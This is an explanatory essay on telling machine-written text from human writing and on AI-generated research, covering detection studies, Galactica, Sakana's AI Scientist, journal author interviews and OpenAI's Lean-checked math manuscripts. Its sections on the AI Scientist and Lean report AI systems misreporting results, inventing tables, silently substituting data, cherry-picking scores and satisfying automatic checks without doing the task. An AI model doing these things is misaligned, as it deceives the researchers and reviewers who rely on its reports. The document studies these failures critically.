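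### Readers and GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* also reports how well readers could recognise the models' news articles. About 80 Americans per model saw the titles and subtitles of 25 news stories, each followed by either the real article or a generated one of about 200 words. Their accuracy was 86% for a deliberately bad model, 76% for the smallest ordinary model, and 52% for the full GPT-3, barely better than guessing. Accuracy was also 52% for GPT-3 articles of about 500 words.

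Only 12% of readers correctly identified one generated article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, as machine-written. According to the subtitle, which came from the real story, opponents of gay marriage will form their own denomination. But in the generated text, the people who leave are the ones who voted *against* stricter rules on gay clergy. The article also describes an earlier split in 1968, in which members left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. That church actually merged with the Methodists that year. A reader needs some church history to catch the second error, but can catch the first by comparing the text with the subtitle.

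*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test, in which 780 people each judged five stories, news articles or recipes. Their accuracy was 57.9% when the machine text came from GPT-2 and 49.9% when it came from GPT-3. The researchers then trained other groups with written instructions, practice examples, or human and machine texts side by side. The best method raised accuracy to 55%.

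The readers' explanations suggest why they did so badly. Comments on form, such as spelling and tone, were nearly twice as common as comments on content. Readers also drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. For example, some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a person, and others took them as a sign of a machine. But the readers were online workers who earned $1.25 for the whole task, so they had little reason to read closely.

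Closer reading did find differences. *Scarecrow*, the annotation method in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), has people mark errors in a passage. With the best settings, GPT-3 seemed at first to make no more errors than human journalists. The researchers checked a sample of the marked errors and estimated that 48% of those in GPT-3's text were real errors, compared with 9% in the human articles. The human news paragraphs had far fewer faults, though readers in the other studies could hardly tell the two kinds of text apart.

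In *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the titles of 50 papers from leading medical journals and asked it for abstracts. Four of the researchers, who were used to reading such abstracts, judged a mixture of real and generated ones. They correctly identified 68% of the generated abstracts and mistook 14% of the real ones for generated ones. A verdict of "real" therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.86 / 0.32, or about 2.7, nearly the same as for the recombined peer reviews in the Trieste study.

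ChatGPT had invented all the results, but its patient numbers were of the right size, with many more patients in studies of common conditions such as high blood pressure than in studies of rare ones. SCIgen's grammar doesn't connect a topic to its numbers in this way, so *Rooter* measured latency in degrees Celsius. The better imitation made ChatGPT's abstracts more dangerous, because a plausible number of patients isn't evidence that anyone was treated.

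### Readers and software in 2026

Most readers have not improved. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found accuracy generally close to chance for text. For application statements and academic writing, average accuracy was 58%. In one study of conversations, people who knew their partner might be a chatbot got 85% right, compared with 52% for people who weren't warned, though only 21 people took part.

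The review is somewhat too pessimistic because Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of readers and ignored how many texts each one judged. Two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy programme identified the machine-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but by this method their results don't count as better than chance.

Practice seems to help people a great deal in recognising generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested whether people could tell articles by GPT-4o from articles by human journalists. Those who rarely or never used language models for writing did little better than guess, but were confident in their answers. Five people who often used them for writing did very well. In a series of tests that included newer models and attempts to evade detection, their majority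 vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. These five recognised overused words and vague, optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers tended to take correct grammar as a sign of a human author, although people make more mistakes than the models do.

Telling a program from a person can be hard even when judges can ask questions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), people chatted with a person and a program at the same time and had to pick the person. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character. They picked ELIZA, a program from 1966, 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, which had no such instructions, 21%. By this measure, ELIZA slightly outdid a model that was far more capable at almost everything else. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Turing test in Finnish, the researchers expected the language and culture to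 give the model away. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. That is too few games to rule out a modest ability to tell the model from a person.

Software is now much better than most people at telling machine-written text from human writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave general-purpose language models a document and asked whether a person or a machine had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, each recognised 97% of fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the results do little to promote its product, since another general model performed about as well and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

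The table compares these results with those of human readers. Its last column gives the likelihood ratio of a verdict that a machine wrote the text.

| Judge | Share of machine text flagged | Share of human text flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced readers (Russell and colleagues) | 57% | 52% | 1.1 |
| Researchers reading abstracts (Gao and colleagues) | 68% | 14% | 4.9 |
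| Frequent users, judging alone (Russell and colleagues) | 93% | 4% | 23 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Desai and colleagues) | 97% | 0.01% | About 9,400 |

The texts differ between studies, and the last ratio depends on a single error, so the true ratio could easily be five times smaller. Gemini also flagged 0.5% of a set of recent news articles that Pangram classified as human, though some of these may have been machine-written.

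These verdicts are about who wrote a text, not whether it is right. Identifying a SCIgen paper also shows that it is wrong, because everything SCIgen writes is nonsense. But a language model can describe a real experiment or an invented one in much the same prose, so correctly detecting that a model wrote a paper may not help the reader judge the result.

### Galactica's three days

On 15 November 2022, Meta put Galactica, a language model for science, online. Meta had trained it on about 48 million papers, textbooks and lecture notes, along with encyclopedias, scientific websites and data on chemical compounds and proteins. Meta said the model could summarise research, solve mathematical problems, write encyclopedia articles and scientific code, and annotate molecules and proteins. The website carried a warning that the output could be unreliable.

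Users soon got Galactica to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, including an encyclopedia article on the history of bears in space and a paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Michael Black, who directs a Max Planck institute in Germany, asked it about subjects he knew and reported that the answers were "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". In his own field, it cited a paper that did not exist and credited it to a real researcher. Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it".

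Galactica's output resembled SCIgen's, but Meta offered Galactica as a tool for scientists, so an invented reference was a failure at the advertised job. SCIgen's makers wanted to amuse people and embarrass a conference, and a nonsensical paper served both aims. Anyone could expose Galactica's errors without a hoax by asking it about a subject they knew and checking the answer.

Galactica's invented references were also harder to catch. *Rooter* credits Schrödinger with work on computer networks, which a reader who knows the name will recognize as absurd. Galactica attached a plausible title to someone who might well have written such a paper, so a reader had to search for the paper to find out whether it existed.

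Unlike SCIgen, Galactica could do some of what its makers claimed. In Meta's tests it solved 20.4% of the competition mathematics problems in the MATH dataset, against 8.8% for PaLM, a much larger model from Google. Users chose which screenshots to share for their absurdity, so the screenshots showed that Galactica could fail badly but not how often. They were enough to show that nobody should rely on its references without checking them. ChatGPT, which appeared two weeks after Galactica closed, also invented references and went on to attract hundreds of millions of users.

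### What became of the failures

Critics of GPT-2 and GPT-3 presented many failures as signs of a lasting limit. In a well-known example from 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps into an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. When a bear attacks one of the islanders and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with the things they refer to. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea for help, and it generated the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!"

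A current model gives sensible advice, such as backing away slowly and using the sticks to look bigger. This is weak evidence that it understands bears, because the web is full of such advice. But the web was also full of it in 2020, so GPT-2's reply was equally weak evidence that a program trained on text could never help.

Arithmetic was another popular example. GPT-3 got only about 10% of five-digit additions and 29% of two-digit multiplications right, and it could hardly ever reverse the letters of a word. Mahowald and colleagues reported that the usual explanation for the arithmetic failures was that neural networks could not generalise beyond the patterns in their training data. Current leading models do all these tasks routinely. They can work through a long multiplication in writing, or write a short program and run it. Their use of programs supports Mahowald and colleagues' expectation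 that models would need help from other software, though models also became much better at working without it. Reversing words was never a good test of reasoning, because GPT-3 received text as tokens rather than separate letters.

Invented references have lasted longer. A model that can search the web can check whether a paper exists, but not every model does so, and not every user checks. Topaz and colleagues' audit of biomedical papers found that invented references were far more common at the start of 2026 than in 2023. For references, the critics' advice to check what the model writes is as useful now as it was during the three days Galactica's demo was online.

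The more careful critics made fewer forecasts than their readers remember. Mahowald and colleagues wrote that they did not consider functional competence out of reach for models trained on language. Hanson expected progress, though slow. The stronger claim, that systems of this kind would never do more than imitate, came from treating the failures of one model as facts about all its successors. By Bayes' rule, a weak model's failure on a hard test is little evidence of a permanent limit. The model will fail if there is such a limit and will probably fail if there isn't, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

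The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, got 80% of three-digit additions right. The second-largest, with 13 billion parameters and the same kind of training, got fewer than 10% right. Someone who had tested only the smaller model might have concluded that predicting text does not teach a network to add.

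## The AI Scientist and papers that report real experiments

A language model that can write and run programs can carry out experiments that take place inside a computer, as most machine learning experiments do. In 2024 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models for every step of machine learning research, from the first idea to the finished paper. In 2025 human reviewers gave one of its papers scores high enough for acceptance at a workshop.

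### From an idea to a finished paper

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe a system that works in four phases. In the first, a person gives the system a research area, and a language model writes proposals, each with a hypothesis and a list of experiments. The system then searches a database of papers and drops proposals that are too similar to existing work.

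The idea behind the workshop paper concerned a common weakness of neural networks. A network may learn to work out the arithmetic expressions it was trained on but fail on new combinations of the same numbers and operations. The system proposed adding a penalty during training:

training loss = prediction error + λ × change in representation from one symbol to the next

A representation is a list of numbers that the network uses internally, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The hypothesis was that discouraging abrupt changes would help the network combine familiar parts in new ways.

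In the second phase, a model writes a program to test the idea, and the system runs it. If the program crashes, the system saves the error message and marks the attempt as buggy. If it finishes, the system plots the results and shows the graphs to a model that can read images. That model can also mark the attempt as buggy, for instance because a graph is misleading. The system then picks several attempts to build on, repairing the buggy ones and improving the ones that work. One attempt can have several successors, so the attempts form a tree.

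This tree search has four stages. The system first looks for any version that runs, then tunes its settings, then carries out the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method to see which matter. After each stage, a model chooses the best attempt as the starting point for the next. The system also repeats selected experiments with different random numbers to measure how much the results vary.

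In the third phase, a model writes the paper from a summary of the results and searches for work to cite. In the last phase, an Automated Reviewer generates five reviews and combines them into a decision. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

### Numbers from a program

The AI Scientist's graphs show numbers that a program computed and saved, unlike SCIgen's graphs, which its grammar filled with invented results. Anyone with The AI Scientist's code can therefore run it again and compare the results.

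The prose is less reliable, because the language model that writes it may misreport the results. Yamada and colleagues found that the system sometimes described a negative result as an improvement, or made up details such as the hardware it had used. Early versions invented whole tables when they had no data for them. The team advises against taking the papers' scientific content at face value.

A program can also produce a real number that doesn't support the paper's claim. This happened in the workshop paper.

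### Three papers among 43

The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was part of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. It invited papers about deep learning methods that had produced disappointing results. With the organisers' consent, Sakana's team submitted three generated papers, which were among the 43 the workshop reviewed. The reviewers knew that some submissions were machine-made, but not which ones, and could decline to review any that might be machine-made.

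The paper on the training penalty reported that the penalty did not help. It received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers, on mislabelled training data and on detecting crop pests, scored below the acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the first paper, but the team withdrew it, as everyone had agreed beforehand.

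Nobody edited the papers, but people selected the most promising outputs at each stage:

| Submitted paper | Ideas to choose from | Experimental runs | Finished drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training penalty | 25 (shared) | 8 | 24 |
| Mislabelled data | 25 (shared) | 6 | 7 |
| Crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The team picked one idea, one run and one draft for each paper, choosing the three submissions from 37 drafts. An earlier report by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) mentions only about 40 ideas in total, not 161. The team also checked that the code ran and matched the idea, and that the citations and figures displayed properly. For the pest paper, they chose the dataset as well.

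The team argues, correctly, that this filtering only saved money, since the system would have produced the same three papers without it. But the result reflects the best of 37 drafts, and a typical draft would probably have done worse. The bar was also low, since the workshop accepted 70% of papers. At that rate, about two of three average submissions would have been accepted.

Unlike the conference that accepted *Rooter*, this workshop had reviewers who plainly read the paper. They discussed the method and results, asked why the penalty should have worked, and wanted tests on other kinds of network. Two of the three reviewers allowed the team to publish their reviews.

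The reviewer who gave the 7, and who was "confident but not absolutely certain" of the assessment, described the penalty as applying to the network's hidden state, its running record of what it has read so far. The code actually applied it to the numbers that represent each input symbol. This made the numbers for neighbouring symbols, such as "3" and "+", more similar, and it is not obvious why that would help the network learn arithmetic. The team had warned that the paper's description could mislead readers on this point.

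The team also found that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set, because the program had generated both at random without checking for duplicates. The experiment was meant to test whether a network could handle new combinations. Its accuracy figures were real, but with so much overlap they are weak evidence about generalisation, even for a negative result. A reviewer could hardly have found the overlap without the code.

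Other mistakes were visible in the paper itself. It credited a 2016 textbook with inventing a type of network that dates from 1997, and it made a claim that one of its graphs contradicted. Neither published review mentions these mistakes.

The team judged this paper a borderline acceptance for a workshop and concluded that none of the three met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions that year.

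### When two committees read the same paper

To judge their Automated Reviewer, Yamada and colleagues needed to know how reliable human reviewers are. They used an experiment from 2021, in which NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Leaving out withdrawn papers, the decisions were:

| | Committee B accepted | Committee B rejected |
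|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepted | 99 | 107 |
| Committee A rejected | 96 | 462 |

The team treated committee A's decisions as the truth. By that standard, committee B wrongly rejected 107 of 206 papers, a false negative rate of 0.52, and wrongly accepted 96 of 558, a false positive rate of 0.17. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance is therefore:

(1 − 0.52) / 0.17 = 0.48 / 0.17 ≈ 2.8

An acceptance by committee B raises the probability that committee A accepted the same paper from 27% to 51%.

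This ratio measures agreement between committees, not whether the papers were sound. If the committees agree only because both have some ability to recognise sound work, an acceptance is at least this strong as evidence of soundness, because committee A's mistakes lower the measured agreement. But they may also agree because they like the same topics or writing style, in which case an acceptance could be no evidence of soundness.

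Acceptance by the workshop was probably weaker evidence than acceptance by NeurIPS. Suppose half of the workshop's submissions deserved acceptance. Even if it accepted all of those, it had to accept 40% of the rest to reach its 70% acceptance rate. The likelihood ratio could then be at most 1 / 0.4 = 2.5.

The Automated Reviewer is more lenient than a human committee. It accepted 83% of the papers that ICLR had accepted, but also 45% of those ICLR had rejected, a ratio of about 1.8. On papers from 2025, which its model could not have seen in training, the ratio was about 1.6. Its rejections are more informative than the human committee's. It rejected 17% of the papers ICLR had accepted and 55% of those ICLR had rejected, a ratio of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for the human committee. This comparison is rough because the papers came from different conferences. The team also used the reviewer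 to show that newer language models produce better papers. That trend is plausible, but the evidence for it depends on a lenient reviewer.

### What outsiders found in the code

Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested the first version of the AI Scientist, which needed the user to supply a working program to start from, in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025). Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The system labelled well-known techniques as new, and one experiment meant to save energy used more computation. Several papers contained invented numbers, and some still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but were impressed that each one cost only $6 to $15 and took 3.5 hours of human involvement.

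The second version, which produced the workshop paper, writes its own starting program. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested it alongside a similar system, Agent Laboratory. They invented a task that could not have appeared in any training data, in which a program must work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. Neither system trained on the test data or deliberately chose flattering measures of success. But both sometimes used only part of the supplied data, or replaced it with data they had generated, without disclosing this in the papers they wrote.

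Both systems also tended to report the experiments with the best test scores, even when the same methods had done poorly on other data. This inflates results even if every number is real. Suppose a system tests 20 variants of a method on 1,000 questions each, and every variant has a true accuracy of 70%. By chance alone, the best of the 20 scores will be nearly 73% on average, so a paper that reports only that variant describes an improvement that doesn't exist.

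These faults are hard to find in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for them. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the code and the logs of the whole process. They recommend that journals require the code and logs for AI-generated research.

People have the same difficulty. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes another research system, which reported 19 discoveries. Outside reviewers who read the papers judged 13 of the discoveries sound and at least slightly new, but only six still qualified after an expert had also read the code.

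The makers of rival systems have found more problems, though they have an interest in doing so. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a paper by The AI Scientist that claimed to use standard particle-physics simulators, although its code fitted a simple formula to data it had made up. *ScientistOne* (2026) counted seven errors in the scores reported in the system's papers, more than for any other system it examined. In two of them, the program tuned its settings during the search but skipped the tuning in the final evaluation, so the reported score differed from the finished program's.

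A sound experiment may also test somebody else's idea. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 research documents written by language models. The experts judged that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it without credit, and the original authors confirmed these cases. Plagiarism software did not detect the copying.

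### Ideas before and after the experiments

A research proposal can sound promising whether or not the method works. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how much this matters by having people carry out the proposals. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from a language model above ideas from human researchers. In the new study, 43 researchers each received a random idea from a topic they had chosen, without being told its source. A language model had written 24 of the ideas and people the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

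| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas | Language model's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, as a proposal | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| Overall, after the experiments | 3.97 | 3.41 |
| Change in overall score | −0.63 | −1.98 |
| Change in effectiveness score | −0.05 | −1.88 |

The overall score of the human ideas also fell, perhaps because reviewers are stricter with a finished paper than with a proposal. The score of the model's ideas fell by 1.35 points more than that of the human ideas, which directly measures how much better the model's ideas looked as proposals than after they were tested. The difference was larger for effectiveness, at 1.83 points, where reviewers of the proposals had to guess how well a method would work and later reviewers could see the results.

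The model's ideas scored higher as proposals, and the human ideas scored higher after the experiments. With only 43 ideas, the final difference was too small to show that the human ideas were better. There is much stronger evidence that the scores of the model's ideas fell further. A reader who used the proposals' scores to choose between human and machine ideas would have been misled.

The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model far weaker than current ones, so the gap may be very different now. Judging ideas by their text was still a problem in 2026. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared 26 research ideas that their authors had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge reading only the text preferred the untested version in ten cases. Some of the rewrites may have been improvements, but the judge had no results to confirm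 this.

### Questions for the authors

Journals have started to check whether the people who submit papers understand them. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) had a particular reason to do so, because its submissions had tripled in a year and single-author submissions had increased thirteenfold. Nihar Shah, one of the three researchers behind the test with coloured shapes, was also one of TMLR's editors-in-chief. According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report, in August 2026 he picked ten papers that the journal was about to reject without review and invited their authors to be interviewed.

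One author withdrew the paper, another was too busy, and a third missed the appointment. Shah asked the other seven papers' authors about the problem they had studied, their notation and their claimed results, and then about technical details. One paper's author answered everything. Three papers' authors could explain the general idea but struggled with the details. The remaining three papers each had a sole author, who could not answer the basic questions. Two of these authors seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers, and the third could not find where the paper supported key results claimed in its abstract.

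Shah rejected all ten papers. The one whose author had answered every question contained a major error in a main result, which the author acknowledged. So an author can understand a paper that is wrong, and a language model could write a correct paper that its submitter doesn't understand. The interviews test whether someone can take responsibility for the work, so a journal still has to check the work itself.

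Three failures in seven interviews cannot show how common the problem is, since Shah chose papers that were already heading for rejection. He also had no comparison group of authors who wrote good papers, some of whom might stumble over technical details too. But an author who can't explain the problem their paper addresses is hard to excuse. Two authors who had failed the basic questions later sent written answers, which the Pangram detector classified as entirely AI-generated.

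The trial took Shah 20 to 25 hours for eight papers, which is too long for a journal to do it routinely. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026), a project that Shah also worked on, tested an automated exam. A language model reads a paper and writes eight questions, such as why the authors made a choice that the paper doesn't explain, or when the method would fail. In the study, 31 researchers had 15 minutes to answer questions on one of their own papers and another 15 minutes for a paper they did not know.

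A randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper is higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time. Researchers did about as badly on unfamiliar papers in their own field as on papers outside it, so general expertise wasn't enough. But 机器之心 reports that the lowest error rate was about 20%, so the test could fail one genuine author in five. Someone submitting a generated paper would also have more time to study it than these researchers had with the unfamiliar one. Payan and colleagues warn that a poor result should not by itself count as proof of misconduct, and that a knowledgeable author can still fabricate data.

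TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announced that from January 2027 some authors will have to take this exam before their submissions receive full review. The journal will also expect more ambitious work. If anyone could produce a piece of research with a few generic prompts to an AI system, the journal will treat it as a class project.

*Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to the 2027 ICLR conference and ten arXiv papers that have blanks where results should be, or notes that the numbers are placeholders. One note reads "All values are simulated placeholder results". The notes don't establish whether AI was involved, or whether anyone later ran the experiments. Without the notes, the tables of placeholder numbers would have looked like any others.

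## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers in one day, all produced by a language model. The result of a mathematics paper is its proof, which anyone with enough knowledge and time can check on the page, whereas a reader of an experimental paper has to trust that somebody ran the experiment.

### Three hours a result

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.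 In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost of this computing at $100 to $1,000.

The 372 groups cover about 9% of the problems the model was given. OpenAI counted 63% of the groups as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems. SCIgen has no comparable failure rate because it can produce a paper on anything.

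One manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals 0) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip, with a horizontal coordinate between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Before the release, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from thin regions along the strip's edges, which narrow with height. The manuscript proves that there are none beyond 7/8 and, by symmetry, none below 1/8. The number of primes below *x* therefore differs from the standard prediction by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal". OpenAI said that this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours.

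*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, includes a manuscript on how many colours are needed to colour every point of an infinite flat sheet so that no two points exactly one centimetre apart have the same colour. Seven colours were already known to be enough. The manuscript proves that five are not, so the minimum is six or seven.

### How Lean checks a proof

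With many of the papers, OpenAI released code in Lean, the proof-checking language. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, uses Lean mainly because of Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked and that new proofs can build on. Here is a complete statement and proof:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat) :
    2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) := by
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
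```

The first two lines state that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*) for any natural numbers *a* and *b*, which means that the sum of two even numbers is even. The last line is the proof. "rw" is short for "rewrite", and "Nat.mul_add" is the name of a rule for multiplying out brackets, which Lean's own library proves. The rule turns the right-hand side into 2*a* + 2*b*, which matches the left-hand side and finishes the proof. Lean expands the line into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. If someone changes the last plus to a minus, Lean rejects the proof because the rule no longer fits.

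Long proofs work in the same way. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory a person could do this by hand, but there are far too many steps. Theorems with formal proofs now include Fermat's Last Theorem.

The check greatly reduces how much a person has to read. The paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long, but it takes only nine lines of Lean to state its main theorem. Those lines use Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, and Leech and colleagues think this leaves little room for rigging. Someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check.

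A person still has to compare those nine lines with the paper's claim, and can easily misread them. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so "3 - 5 = 0" is a theorem. Someone who forgets this can prove a statement that looks right but means something else. According to Leech and colleagues, four days after the release nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

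There are also ways to get past the checker. Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof, and it allows extra assumptions. Both are easy to find if someone looks, since Lean can list everything a theorem assumes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, adds that AI models sometimes satisfy an automatic check without doing the task, and that Lean has had a soundness bug, which could let it accept a false proof. It argues that Lean code carries an important signal, but that AI-written code needs some tests first. By mid-November nobody had run these tests systematically on OpenAI's code.

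Lean also accepts both the theorem about even numbers and the one about the zeta function, so people have to decide which results matter. It doesn't check whether a paper credits earlier work, either. Credit was already in dispute because experts had accused OpenAI in August of research misconduct over an earlier batch of results, as Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports.

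### Forty-two per cent of what

The circulating figures for the share of checked papers count different things. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, gives OpenAI's own count. The Xena post gives another, and a passage from it, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), is about what the code proves.

| Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 42% | Main results that OpenAI said it had formalised (300), as a share of the 719 manuscripts left after three withdrawals |
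| About 45% | Papers that came with any Lean code, as a share of all 722 |
| 38 of 290 (13%) | Theorems whose Lean code does not even state the paper's main theorem, as a share of those that came with code |

One of the 38 is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture, though Xena calls the corollary impressive in itself. OpenAI had said only that some Lean code went with the paper, and Xena's impression is that the company published before all the formal proofs were finished.

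Subtracting the 38 from the 290 leaves 252, well short of the 300 that OpenAI reported, though the two counts may group papers and theorems differently. A reader can't tell from either percentage whether Lean has checked a particular paper's main theorem, and has to open the code and compare it with the paper.

### One wrong sign

On 7 October, less than 24 hours after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

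A sign error is a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse. It can be harmless or invalidate a proof. Suppose a construction works only if a certain number is not zero. The author calculates the number as 5 + 5 = 10 and writes another forty pages based on the construction. If the second 5 should have been −5, the number is 0, and those forty pages are about something the author has not shown to exist. A second paper that starts from the same construction also proves nothing, even if its own reasoning is correct.

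Other manuscripts in the release depend on each other too. One addresses whether a single algorithm can determine if any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other results from the release, so an error in either would invalidate it. A formal proof exposes this kind of dependence because a citation does not count as proof in Lean, so the code must either prove the borrowed result or list it as an assumption.

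OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the changes included repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an out-of-date citation. A spokesperson called this an iterative process, as with any research manuscript, and Leech and colleagues agree that such repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This figure isn't an error rate, because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest.

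None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is very weak evidence that Lean prevents mistakes. All three withdrawals came from one mistake, and because 55% of the papers had no code, that mistake would more likely than not have started in one of them even if Lean made no difference. The better reason to trust Lean is that its kernel checks every step, including the signs.

The same model wrote the sound papers and the unsound ones in the same style and with the same confidence, so readers couldn't tell them apart by how they were written. One of the withdrawn papers was about "Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", which sounds as plausible to an outsider as the titles of the papers that still stand. OpenAI warned in the repository's notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", but that warning covers more than half the collection. To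 find the error, a person or program had to follow the calculation. This took less than a day, so checking the content does work, but finding one mistake quickly doesn't mean that anyone could soon check hundreds of papers.

### Who does the checking

More than three dozen mathematicians spoke to The Verge, and used words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal". Part of their complaint was that a model can produce a result in the equivalent of three hours, while people outside OpenAI may need months to understand it. Counterexamples can be quick to confirm even when they are hard to find, but only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples.

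The prose made things worse. In October theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a commentator who thought that most of the papers, and perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts. A colleague of the commentator's had got a better-written version of one paper from Claude, Anthropic's model, and the commentator wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same. Some of these papers contain a great deal that even specialists struggle to extract, whereas SCIgen's *Rooter* reads smoothly but has no content. OpenAI promised better exposition and citations in future releases, and said it would fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI.

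Mathematicians also objected to how OpenAI had obtained the results. An independent advisory group that OpenAI had helped to assemble had asked AI companies to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". OpenAI said it had followed the group's advice on publication, but it continued testing, arguing that it needed to keep evaluating its models. The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, reposted the statement on his blog.

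OpenAI published little about how the model worked. It gave the number of problems attempted, the average computing cost per result, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. Leech and colleagues report that only those ten came with prompts. Missing prompts don't affect whether a proof is right, but they make the model much harder to judge, because a prompt could contain only the problem or also hint at the key idea. The average cost per result also doesn't show how much computing went into the roughly 3,600 problems that produced no paper.

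Some of the people who know Lean best were fairly positive. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, with or without Lean, and they sympathise with proposals to formalise the whole subject. But they worry about haste, and argue that such a project, if done badly, would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

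### *Rooter* and the manuscripts compared

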